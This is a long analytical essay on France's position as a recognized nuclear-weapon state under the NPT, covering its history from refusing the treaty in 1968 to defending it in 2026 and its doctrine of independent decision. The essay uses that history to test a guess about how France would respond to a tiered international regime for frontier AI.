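# France as a recognized nuclear-weapon state and its attitude to tiered AI regimes

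## Two-tier regimes and France's place in the nuclear one

France is one of the five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), along with the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and China. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. The UN now counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose membership is disputed. All parties other than the five have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

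The NPT is a tiered regime, meaning an agreement or set of controls that gives different states different rights over the same technology. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no tiers and bans all its members from having nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed states have joined it. France cited their absence and the lack of a credible verification system as reasons for rejecting the ban treaty when it exercised its right of reply at the NPT's 2026 review conference.

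Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create tiered regimes, letting some states develop the most capable models while restricting other states. France's nuclear history suggests how it might react. It is already one of the permitted states in the nuclear regime, and under its doctrine no foreign command controls its deterrent. Presumably, it would also want a permitted place in an AI regime and would reject a restricted one. Testing this guess first requires identifying the parts of France's nuclear privilege, which it acquired at different times.

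### What each class promises

A tiered regime allows some states, the *holders*, to have a restricted technology and forbids it to the others, the *non-holders*. The NPT's terms for them are "nuclear-weapon State" and "non-nuclear-weapon State".

Under Article I, as worded in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each holder undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including other holders. Each also undertakes not to help, encourage or induce a non-holder to make or acquire them. Because this second ban covers only non-holders, Article I does not stop one holder from helping another to build or maintain its own weapons.

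Article I's wording on control matters for current French policy. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", under which European partners associate themselves with French deterrence while France alone decides on the use of its weapons. Giving an ally a share in that decision would conflict with Article I. Macron's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the 2026 review conference that the policy complied fully with the treaty.

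In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise in return not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Non-holders also submit to inspection. Civilian power programmes and bomb programmes can use much of the same material and equipment, so a promise not to build weapons would be hard to trust unless an outside body kept count of the uranium and plutonium. Article III gives that job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each non-holder must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all such material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Holders have no equivalent duty under the article, but they share a duty with all other parties not to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-holder unless safeguards apply. French sales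 of reactor fuel abroad are therefore part of how the treaty is enforced, as well as part of the trade it permits.

In return, the non-holders get Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, so long as they comply with Articles I and II. It also commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. French diplomats stress that these benefits are conditional. Lazar-Sury (2026) said in *Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury* that all parties are entitled to them provided they meet their non-proliferation obligations.

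The other half of the return is Article VI, which commits every party, holder or not, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. On paper this makes the upper tier provisional, since the holders have agreed to negotiate about giving up the weapons that set them apart. But the article contains no deadline, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty, including its two classes, indefinitely. France's own record is mixed. Lazar-Sury, speaking for France on 1 May 2026, cited a 50% reduction of the French arsenal since the 1990s as proof of commitment to Article VI. Two months earlier Macron had announced the first increase in the French warhead stockpile since 1992. *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* (Fried, 2026) treats that decision as a possible erosion of France's old rule of keeping the smallest arsenal that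 would deter.

Non-holders and campaigners have long complained that the bargain is lopsided. The parties review the treaty at a conference about every five years, and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. After the 2026 conference, Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for frustrating disarmament, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, instead attributed the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty's articles bind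 the parties whether or not a conference agrees on anything.

### The date that sorts them

In Article IX, paragraph 3, the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

France had met this condition almost seven years before the cutoff. On 13 February 1960 it exploded a device of about 70 kilotons, code-named Gerboise Bleue, near Reggane in the Algerian Sahara, which was then under French rule. That test was enough for France to fit the definition from the first day, because the definition does not depend on the size of an arsenal, good conduct, or even membership of the treaty. France had abstained in the UN vote on the text (the IAEA printed the list of votes alongside the treaty) and refused to sign in 1968.

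The cutoff had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to meet it, and a later test cannot change a state's class. The only legal way to add a sixth nuclear-weapon state is to amend the treaty, which Article VIII makes very hard. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. France and the other four nuclear-weapon states can therefore each block the addition of a sixth.

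### The weapon, the recognition and the Council seat

People often call France a "nuclear power" or "one of the five" without saying whether they mean that it has nuclear weapons, that it is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, or that it has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, with a veto over the Council's substantive decisions. Today the five recognized nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's five permanent members, and all of them have the weapon. The recognized states consult one another in a forum called the P5 process, after the Council's "permanent five". France became its chair in the summer of 2026, as Lazar-Sury had announced in her closing remarks to the review conference.

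India shows that a state can have nuclear weapons without being recognized as a nuclear-weapon state. It set off its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff in Article IX of the NPT, and tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, adopted on 6 June, affirmed that under the NPT neither country can have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. It called on both to stop their weapons programmes and encouraged other governments to block exports that might help those programmes. It also endorsed a communiqué issued two days earlier by the foreign ministers of the five recognized states, including France's.

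India can join the treaty only in its lower tier and would have to disarm first. A 2024 United Nations paper for the preparatory committee of the 2026 conference records the parties' call on states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states, without preconditions, and to put their facilities under IAEA safeguards. India has stayed out, so it has neither the rights the treaty gives nuclear-weapon states nor the duties it places on the others. Pakistan and Israel are in much the same position. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, which brings the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

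China before 1971 also shows that nuclear weapons and a permanent Council seat do not always go together. The People's Republic tested its first device in October 1964, well before the cutoff, but the government in Taipei, which had no nuclear weapons, still occupied China's permanent seat. In June 1968, the Council adopted resolution 255 on protecting states that gave up the bomb. The resolution put the main burden of responding to a nuclear attack on the Council's nuclear-weapon-state members, although one of the five permanent members was not then a nuclear-weapon state. The seat changed hands on 25 October 1971. Secretary-General U Thant (1971), in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*, reported 76 votes in the General Assembly for seating Beijing's representatives, 35 against and 17 abstentions. The adopted text bases the decision on which government lawfully represents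 China and does not mention nuclear weapons.

France became a permanent member of the UN Security Council in 1945, when the UN Charter came into force, fifteen years before it had a nuclear bomb. Its veto therefore cannot be a reward for the bomb, though the bomb may since have affected its standing there.

In France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026), delivered to the review conference on 27 April 2026, Barrot spoke first of the responsibility that falls to a permanent member of the Security Council and then, separately, of France as "a nuclear-weapon state under the terms of this treaty". He argued that the treaty had lasted because its architects "did not seek to deny the balance of power ...".

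### Seats in an AI regime

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those that can each handle many kinds of work. This definition is relative, so a model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable in two years. The NPT, by contrast, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device by the end of 1966, a criterion that never needs reassessing. Any agreement that restricted frontier AI would need a person or body to keep updating the threshold, or would have to tie it to a measurable quantity and accept that it will become outdated.

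A *holder's seat* is a recognized right to develop or keep the restricted technology. A state can have the technology without the seat, as India does with nuclear weapons under the NPT. A country whose companies had trained a frontier model could be in the same position if other governments wrote an agreement that left it out of the permitted group. An AI agreement could also grant a state the right to build frontier models before anyone there had built one. This cannot happen under the NPT, because recognition depends on a past nuclear explosion.

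A *rule-maker's seat* is a place among those who write or enforce the rules, whether or not the state has the technology. Some non-holders have such seats in the nuclear regime. Under Article VIII, a non-holder on the IAEA's Board of Governors can block an amendment to the treaty, just as France can. France has a holder's seat but was never a depositary, a government that receives ratifications and circulates proposed amendments. That role went to only three of the five holders: Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

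### The inference to be tested

The guess about France and AI consists of three premises and a conclusion meant to follow from them.

1. France values its privileged status as a recognized nuclear-weapon state.
2. France values its independence from Washington.
3. France sees AI as comparable to the atom.
4. So France will demand a holder's seat in any tiered regime for frontier AI and will refuse a place in the lower tier.

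The first premise concerns France's recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, rather than its possession of the weapon alone or its Security Council seat. French diplomats do speak of that recognition with some pride. A working paper France submitted for the 2026 review cycle has the phrase "an exemplary nuclear-weapon State" in its title. Emmanuelle Maitre, writing on the French view in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), described keeping dialogue alive among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states as a priority.

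The second goes back to Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959 to 1969. Fried recounts that in a speech on 3 November 1959, de Gaulle argued that nuclear parity between the United States and the Soviet Union had changed the credibility of the American guarantee, and that France needed a force of its own that it could use on its own authority. French nuclear forces still remain outside any allied command. The inference works only if the same wish for independence extends from warheads to computer chips and AI models, many of which are American.

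In the third premise, "comparable" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, matters as much to a country's power, or needs the same kind of international control. A French official might hold any one of these views and reject the others. The inference depends most on the second, because a state that thought AI was dangerous but had little strategic value would have little reason to insist on having it.

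The conclusion combines two predictions, but a government could refuse the lower tier without demanding a place in the upper one. It could stay outside the agreement, as India has done with the NPT and as France did in 1968, or it could seek a role in writing the rules and leave open who may build what.

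## From refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty to defending it

France stayed out of the NPT from 1968 until August 1992 and is now one of its firmest defenders. Its 1960 nuclear test qualified it to join as a nuclear-weapon state, the more favorable of the treaty's two categories of membership, so the reasons it gave for refusing for 24 years need careful reading.

### The empty chair

In 1962 the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee began work in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairs. It had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight neutral or non-aligned ones. France was one of the Western five but never took its seat. French diplomats only observed while the committee negotiated most of the NPT.

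The historian Jonathan Hunt, in the Wilson Center's *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, explains France's empty chair at the Geneva talks as a protest against the presence of non-nuclear states. According to Hunt, de Gaulle dismissed any talks on nuclear arms that included anyone besides the nuclear powers. That position seems inconsistent with France's later charge that the treaty discriminated between states.

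Francis Perrin, High Commissioner of the French atomic energy commission, also thought in terms of rank. In February 1967 he wrote that the five permanent members of the Security Council were also the states in line for the nuclear club because the same deep causes, including geography and demography, lay behind both. He dismissed the arguments made against the treaty within the French government as "an a posteriori justification" of France's decision to build a bomb. He still advised against signing, but wanted France to promise publicly that it would neither give nuclear weapons to states without them nor help such states make them. He described this as constant French policy since 1958. That description was too favorable, since French firms went on building Israel's Dimona reactor and the plutonium plant beside it after 1958.

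### Two complaints in 1968

*The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential note from the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs dated 3 April, explained the ministry's position to French embassies before the UN debate. The ministry refused to support an arrangement that would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States", and added that the treaty was not a real measure of disarmament.

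The officials' line about discrimination referred to the inequality between the two superpowers and other states, although out of context it reads like a defence of the states that would have to go without the bomb. They wrote that the arrangement would work "for the benefit of the two greatest powers", and they called it the most remarkable feature of the negotiation that Washington and Moscow were trying to stabilize the world "under their dual control". This put France among the excluded, although it had the bomb and met the draft's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. The officials ended the note by saying that the treaty would have no implications for France.

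In public, France emphasized disarmament more than inequality. Armand Bérard, France's ambassador to the UN, explained his vote to the UN General Assembly (1968) on 12 June. He gave inequality one sentence, saying that the real problem could not be simply to have the international community confirm the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers. He spent most of the rest on disarmament, saying that years of talks had produced neither disarmament nor even a reduction in armaments. The real problem, he said, was how to make nuclear weapons disappear, and the only solution was for the nuclear powers to agree to stop making them and destroy their stocks. He added that France would be the first to rejoice if true disarmament allowed it to think of giving up its own.

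These complaints have different remedies. Unequal rights could be remedied by giving every state the same rights, including the right to build nuclear weapons. France did not want that. Bérard said it was dangerous for these weapons to multiply and that he fully understood why non-nuclear states would renounce them. The remedy for a treaty that disarms nobody is a disarmament agreement among the states that hold nuclear weapons, and until one exists each keeps what it has. In 1968 France could press this second complaint without giving up any weapons, because such an agreement was, as Bérard himself said, a remote prospect.

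### Abstaining and standing aside

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty that day by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. France abstained, along with India, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and others, most of them African states. Bérard said that France was neither condemning the treaty nor advising others to conclude it. France would not sign but would behave, in the words of a French Ministry of Foreign Affairs note written a month later, "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it" (*The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1968). According to the note, nobody reproached France for abstaining, many non-nuclear delegations seemed to welcome the speech because it made some arguments they agreed with but had not dared to make, and the nuclear powers were pleased with the pledge.

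French officials considered vetoing Security Council resolution 255, which accompanied the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised protection to states that gave up the bomb. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon States, Draft resolution of the Security Council* (1968) identified France as the only permanent member in a position to do so, since three others were sponsors and the fifth, the government in Taipei, would support it. Ten days earlier, ministry lawyers had objected that the text favoured non-nuclear states that signed the treaty over those that did not, ranked aggression by the weapon used, and distinguished between permanent members with nuclear arms and those without, but they did not recommend a veto. On 19 June the UN Security Council (1968) adopted the resolution by ten votes to none, with France, Algeria, Brazil, India and Pakistan abstaining.

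Hunt gives two motives for this restraint in his Wilson Center essay. French leaders hoped the treaty would fix West Germany's non-nuclear status in international law, and they did not want to endanger the American-supplied nuclear material that their civilian programme needed. Perrin had warned that a German bomb would threaten France's "dominant political position" among the six members of the European Communities. France therefore had a direct interest in the treaty's lower tier, as long as it included West Germany.

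An American telegram from the negotiations, catalogued as *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), reports the French ambassador saying that France would not accept IAEA safeguards on its facilities, though it would not object if any of the five nuclear-weapon states made its own arrangement with the agency. France softened this position in 1978, when it signed an agreement allowing the IAEA to inspect civilian material that France chose to offer.

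### Selling reactors and writing the suppliers' rules

France's promise to act like a signatory was tested hardest in the 1970s, when the country was trying to build up a nuclear export industry. In 1974 a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, contracted to design a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs. Pakistan had not signed the NPT, and India had just carried out its first nuclear test.

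The contract did not break the treaty's export rule, which requires safeguards on the goods sold but does not forbid the sale of reprocessing technology. France, Pakistan and the IAEA agreed on safeguards for the plant in March 1976. Washington still pressed both governments to stop the sale. In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's government announced that France would sell no more reprocessing plants until further notice, but it kept the Pakistani contract. It then asked Pakistan to accept a redesigned plant that would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew in 1978, after the company had handed over many of the plans.

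Under a 1975 agreement, France built Iraq a large research reactor near Baghdad, known as Osirak, which was designed to run on weapons-grade uranium. French engineers had developed a less enriched fuel, but Iraq turned it down, and France shipped a first load of the original fuel in 1980. Iraq was an NPT member and the reactor was subject to IAEA inspection, so this sale too was within the rules. Israel thought the reactor was meant for a bomb programme and destroyed it in an air strike in June 1981, before it had started operating, and France never rebuilt it.

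In both cases France kept the letter of Bérard's pledge. A signatory could have made the same sales, and West Germany, which had signed, agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The pledge did not specify how far an exporter should go beyond the treaty's minimum, and France wanted to decide that for itself. When Giscard set up a council on nuclear exports in 1976, one of its first declarations was that France would remain master of its export policy within its international commitments.

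Meanwhile France had joined the group that was writing stricter export rules. After the Indian test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the United States invited the main exporters to confidential talks in London. The talks began in 1975 with seven governments and grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A committee of NPT members already dealt with exports, but a separate group could include France, which was not in the treaty. The new group was not based on a treaty and worked by consensus, so France could block any rule it disliked. France and West Germany opposed a proposal to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and the guidelines published in 1978 left it out. They called for safeguards on exported items and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

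The suppliers' group is also a tiered arrangement, in which states that have the technology set the terms on which others may buy it. Many would-be buyers called it a cartel. France took part in the group's London meetings from the start, although it had never taken its seat on the committee in Geneva.

France was later flexible in the group. In 1992 the members adopted the condition France had once resisted, and French sales to India stopped for some years. In 2008 France supported an exemption that let members sell civilian nuclear goods to India again, although India had tested weapons and remained outside the NPT. France signed its own nuclear cooperation agreement with India within weeks. Its support for the exemption suggests that keeping the treaty's classes intact was not its main concern.

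### Joining in 1992

President François Mitterrand announced on 3 June 1991, as part of a disarmament plan, that France had decided in principle to join the treaty. It joined on 3 August 1992, according to *France Signed the NPT* (1992), which attributes the long refusal to a principle of equity and the wish for an independent foreign policy. The treaty was still as unequal as when France refused to sign it in 1968, so changes in the surrounding circumstances must explain the decision.

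Historians usually cite several changes to explain France's shift on the treaty, some more convincing than others. The end of the Cold War best fits France's 1968 objections. French officials had disliked the treaty chiefly as a tool of joint American and Soviet control, and little of that partnership remained by the summer of 1991.

The Gulf War made the spread of nuclear weapons seem a more urgent problem, and Iraq, a former French customer, turned out to have a large secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the main part of it in the weeks after Mitterrand's announcement, so the discovery can't have prompted the decision, though it may have helped to carry it through.

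Another common explanation is that other holdouts were joining. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and China in March 1992, which left France as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside it. But China announced its intention to join two months after France did, so French leaders could at most have anticipated that isolation.

France also had a reason to join before 1995, when the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty and for how long, because only parties could vote. Its European partners, all of them already members, were moving towards a common foreign policy, and France would have been an awkward exception if it had stayed out. It is hard to say how much these considerations mattered. Joining required little of France in any case, since it had already promised to behave like a member and would not have to give up any weapons.

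### Extension, and six more tests

France held the presidency of the European Union in the first half of 1995 and campaigned for the treaty to last indefinitely. In April it joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in sponsoring a new Security Council resolution on protection for non-nuclear members of the treaty. In 1968 it had abstained on an earlier resolution that three of the others had written.

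The extension conference agreed on 11 May to make the treaty permanent. In the same package, the nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their commitment to negotiate on disarmament, and the parties called for "utmost restraint" in nuclear testing until a test ban was ready. On 13 June the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end the testing pause Mitterrand had begun in 1992. France carried out six explosions in Polynesia between September 1995 and January 1996, amid protests across the Pacific. Many non-nuclear states felt cheated, because they had just given up their best leverage, the treaty's expiry date. The conference text did not forbid the tests, and Chirac said they would make further tests unnecessary.

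He then closed the test site, and France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. In 1998 France and Britain became the first nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. In May 2026 Lazar-Sury said France's disarmament measures included dismantling the test site, giving up its land-based missiles, cutting its submarine and airborne forces by a third, and irreversibly dismantling the plants that had made material for its bombs.

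The campaign group ICAN France (2026), a critic of French nuclear policy, argued in its briefing for the 2026 conference that France is legally bound to disarm and therefore cannot treat nuclear weapons as a permanent basis of its military policy. It cited the 1995 commitment and the "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000, in which the nuclear-weapon states promised to eliminate their arsenals. Bérard had made much of the same argument in 1968, but ICAN France directed it at France.

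### The ban treaty and the keystone

In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. France again stayed away from the negotiations, and on the day of adoption France, the United States and Britain declared that they did not intend ever to join. The ban treaty has no tiers and requires members to eliminate any nuclear weapons they have, so at least on paper it addresses both of the complaints France made in 1968.

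The French delegation's *Droit de réponse de la France* (2026) explained why France still opposes the ban treaty. Besides the objections on membership and verification, it argued that the ban treaty cannot count as an "effective" disarmament measure under the NPT, and it denied that a customary rule against nuclear weapons is emerging that could bind states outside the ban treaty. The argument about effectiveness goes back to 1968, when Bérard said that disarmament needed the agreement of the nuclear powers, which the ban treaty does not have. France no longer makes its earlier complaint about discrimination.

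Barrot's speech to the review conference in April 2026 completed the reversal. He demanded an "intrusive and complete" verification regime for Iran and said Tehran had crossed every red line. Covering the speech for the Turkish agency Anadolu, Serap Dogansoy wrote that Paris regards the NPT as the "clé de voûte", or keystone, of international security. Lazar-Sury used the English word "cornerstone" four days after the speech.

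This praise came when France had little good to say about other limits on nuclear arms. In his 2 March speech announcing forward deterrence and a larger arsenal, Macron called the treaties that used to restrain nuclear stockpiles "a field of ruins" (Stetler, 2026, *Is Macron Greenlighting a New US-Led Nuclear Arms Race?*). He also said France would stop publishing the size of its stockpile. Two months later, the French delegation told the conference that France still had high ambitions for transparency and pointed to the full national report it had submitted.

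One French demand in 2026 recalls 1968 in seeking equality among the states that have nuclear weapons. Lazar-Sury supported an American proposal for talks on strategic stability among several powers, on condition that they take place "on an equitable basis", because, she said, France and Britain are in a radically different situation from nuclear-weapon states with "disproportionate arsenals".

### Tiers in principle, or tiers that others write

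Much of this history contradicts the idea that France objects in principle to giving states different rights over the same technology. France walked away from Geneva because too many states had a seat there. It wanted West Germany kept in the lower tier, helped to run a suppliers' club, supported making the NPT permanent, and rejected a ban treaty that forbids the weapon to everyone who joins. Some evidence does suggest an objection in principle, including the line about legalizing discrimination and the 24 years France went without formal recognition because it refused to join the NPT. France also abstained alongside Algeria and India, which attacked the treaty package as discriminatory.

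The rival reading is that France objects to tiers written by other states. This explains the resentment of "dual control" in the 1968 note much better. It also explains why France came to London, where it could veto any rule, and why it sponsored the Security Council's assurances in 1995 after abstaining in 1968. But if authorship were decisive, France would not have joined the NPT in 1992, since it had no hand in drafting the treaty, was not a depositary and obtained no amendments.

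A weaker form of the second reading is still tenable. In 1968 France seems to have objected to a treaty that two stronger powers had designed and would run, leaving it a nuclear-weapon state in name but with no real say. By 1992 those two no longer ran the treaty together, and membership offered a vote on its future. Michel Debré, the foreign minister, had hinted at such pragmatism in August 1968, when he wrote to de Gaulle that France must keep its hands free but must also understand the limits of its power. A simpler explanation fits the dates almost as well. France had nothing to gain by signing in 1968, but by 1992 it had something to lose by staying out. The record can't fully separate the two explanations.

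The NPT never offered France the lower tier, so neither reading covers the case that matters most for an AI regime, in which France is offered that tier. When a colleague in the Commons asked in 1969 about states that would not sign, the British minister Fred Mulley replied that France, as a nuclear power, "would not be restricted in the way that non-nuclear Powers are restricted" (Hansard, *Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

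The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, came closest to imposing a real constraint on France. It had no tiers, but its effects were unequal. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had finished the atmospheric tests they most needed, while France had yet to develop a hydrogen bomb. France did not sign, nor did it promise in this case to behave as if it had. It continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

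## What independence means in French nuclear doctrine

French officials have called their nuclear force independent since the 1960s, but they use the word in a narrower sense than it suggests. They mainly mean independence of decision, the principle that only the French president decides on the use of French nuclear weapons. No foreign government can order a launch or prevent one by withholding consent.

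The principle rests on very little legal text. The 1958 constitution makes the president head of the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons, and a decree of January 1964 gave the president the power to order the nuclear bombers into action. Macron spelled out how far the principle reaches on 2 March 2026, when he announced forward deterrence at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. Breaking Defense's *Macron calls to increase French nuclear arsenal* (2026) quotes him in English as saying there would be "no sharing in the ultimate decision". He also ruled out any sharing in planning or carrying out a strike. In the French text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he said that France alone would define its vital interests, meaning those it might use nuclear weapons to protect.

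People often confuse this kind of independence with others. A country has independence of production if it can build and maintain its weapons without foreign parts or know-how. It has independence of intelligence if its own satellites, radars and agents can find targets and warn of an attack. Independence of alliance would mean relying on no ally for security, which France has never sought. It was a founding member of NATO in 1949 and still belongs. A briefing by the French institute IRIS (2026) describes alliances as useful but never absolute.

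Britain's submarines carry American-made Trident missiles, but only the prime minister can order their launch. In his speech at Île Longue, Macron called Britain an "independent nuclear power", so he can hardly have been judging independence by who builds the missiles. He does want independent production for France, though. In the same speech he praised the national programme for tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, because it lets France go on making weapons in "total independence and self-sufficiency".

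### An ally's cities and an attacker's losses

In 1959, de Gaulle voiced doubt about the American guarantee because Soviet missiles would be able to reach American cities. An American president who answered an attack on France with nuclear weapons would therefore risk New York for a foreign country. De Gaulle asked Kennedy in Paris in 1961 whether he would really trade New York for Paris. Even a president who had made the promise sincerely could still hesitate to keep it if France were attacked.

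De Gaulle said at the start of his press conference on 15 May 1962 that nuclear weapons held the destiny of every people in suspense. His answer was that France needed its own nuclear force. Pierre Gallois, an air force general, gave the best-known argument that a middling country with a few dozen bombs could deter the Soviet Union.

The argument compares what an attacker stands to gain and to lose. Call V the value to the attacker of defeating France, D the damage France could do in return, and p the chance, in the attacker's eyes, that France would actually do it. Attacking makes no sense when

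p × D > V

France needed only enough nuclear weapons to threaten the Soviet Union with more damage than conquering France was worth, so its arsenal could be smaller than the Soviet one.

De Gaulle thought mostly about the damage, D. *Unfit for purpose*, a study of the first French nuclear forces by Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe, reports what he told his minister Alain Peyrefitte and others in 1962 and early 1963. At one point he wanted to be able to kill "as many Russians as there are Frenchmen", about 48 million people, and at another a quarter or half of the Russian population. Gallois cared more about the probability, p. He thought the slightest doubt about escaping unacceptable damage would deter an attacker, provided that the French weapons could survive a first strike. If they could not, p would fall to zero and the size of D would not matter.

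### McNamara's objection

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, criticized independent nuclear forces at the University of Michigan on 9 June 1962, in an address now known as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*. He proposed that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim at Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities, which would give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. An ally that fired at Moscow on its own would undermine this plan.

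McNamara called limited nuclear forces that operate independently "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He argued that if such a force was small and exposed on airfields, an enemy who expected it to act alone would have a strong reason to destroy it first. He also argued that using it against a great power's cities would amount to suicide, that using it against military targets would barely affect the war, and that its existence would encourage other countries to build their own. Later that month he explained that he had not meant Britain, whose bombers were part of NATO's plans. He objected to separate control, which was what de Gaulle most wanted.

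The French government had already heard this from Perrin of the atomic energy commission, who wrote to de Gaulle in July 1959 that a few bombs risked "producing a dangerous illusion of force and independence". Perrin too had used the word suicide.

Gaullists could reply to the suicide argument that if firing at Soviet cities would be suicidal for France, it would be nearly as suicidal for the United States to do so on France's behalf, which was why they doubted the American guarantee. De Gaulle said in January 1963 that a force able to kill millions of people within seconds was bound to have some influence on an aggressor. Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome* tells an unsourced story from the same year in which the Soviet ambassador warns de Gaulle that he will die in Paris, and de Gaulle replies that they will die together.

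McNamara's was the better judgment of the force France was actually building. The Mirage IV bomber, which went on alert in 1964, could not reach Moscow. Pelopidas and Philippe put the northern route from the base at Cambrai at about 1,650 miles. Refuelling in the air gained the bomber about 300 miles, leaving 1,350 to fly with fuel for at most 860. They estimate that a French bomb on a large Soviet city would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people. If all 36 front-line aircraft had got through and each had hit a separate city, they would have killed fewer than five million people, a tenth of the number de Gaulle sometimes said he needed. Gallois himself told an American intelligence source in 1963 that the Mirage force was already obsolete. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded in 1972 that a Soviet first strike would probably destroy all 18 of France's land-based missiles.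 Pelopidas and Philippe date a credible French deterrent to 1974 at the earliest, when a third missile submarine entered service.

Some French leaders instead saw the force as a way to trigger the use of American nuclear weapons. Hervé Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote to his foreign minister in May 1962 that it was mostly meant to do this "without the Americans being consulted". De Gaulle told Peyrefitte in 1963 that the alliance did not oblige the United States to come in at once, and that the French force was "the starter". Strategists call this a catalytic posture. It requires independence of decision above all, because it would fail if Washington could block the use of the French force. It also requires the American arsenal, so in this respect France still relied on its ally even though it could act alone.

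### Nassau, the shared fleet and NATO

In December 1962 Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau in the Bahamas and agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. In return Britain would assign the submarines to NATO, and could take them back only if it decided that its supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy then offered France missiles on similar terms. Time's *France* reported that nobody yet knew what form the offer might take, and that when a journalist told de Gaulle that Kennedy was offering him the missiles, he answered "Are you really sure?" John Rankin, a Scottish Labour MP, later accused Macmillan of making a defence agreement at Nassau that "included France without her consent", according to Hansard's *Prime Minister and President de Gaulle*.

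On 14 January 1963, at the press conference where he also blocked Britain's entry into the Common Market, de Gaulle rejected the Bahamas agreement on Polaris missiles. In the transcript held by CVCE, an archive on European integration, he said that France had neither submarines that could launch Polaris nor thermonuclear warheads to put on it. He also said that placing French weapons in a multilateral force under foreign command would go against the principle of French defence.

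De Gaulle conceded that under the escape clause France too could in theory take its weapons back in an emergency, but he asked how it could do so in practice in the middle of a nuclear war. A joint force would have its own complex communications and obligations, and withdrawing one part might paralyze the whole force just when it had to act. Britain had settled for a legal right to decide, whereas de Gaulle wanted a force that didn't have to be separated from shared systems before France could use it.

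That summer, Kennedy suggested that if France joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, it might receive American help that would make atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle turned this down too, unwilling to limit French testing in return for American help.

The multilateral force became a plan for a fleet of ships carrying Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries and an American veto over firing. France stayed out and opposed the plan, partly because it would have brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons and tied the country more firmly to Washington. A newspaper report of February 1963, *De Gaulle Determined To Break Up N.A.T.O*, described the fleet as a new obstacle to de Gaulle's plans for a Europe without American forces. President Lyndon Johnson let the project lapse from the end of 1964, which removed one of the main Soviet objections in the NPT talks.

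On 7 March 1966 de Gaulle wrote to Johnson that France would stop taking part in NATO's integrated commands, under which allied officers direct the forces of several countries. In a passage reprinted in Theatrum Belli's *7 mars 1966 le général de Gaulle retire la France*, he said that France meant to recover full sovereignty on its own territory, which he said was impaired by the permanent presence of allied troops and their habitual use of French airspace. Foreign forces had to leave and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Belgium, but France remained in the alliance.

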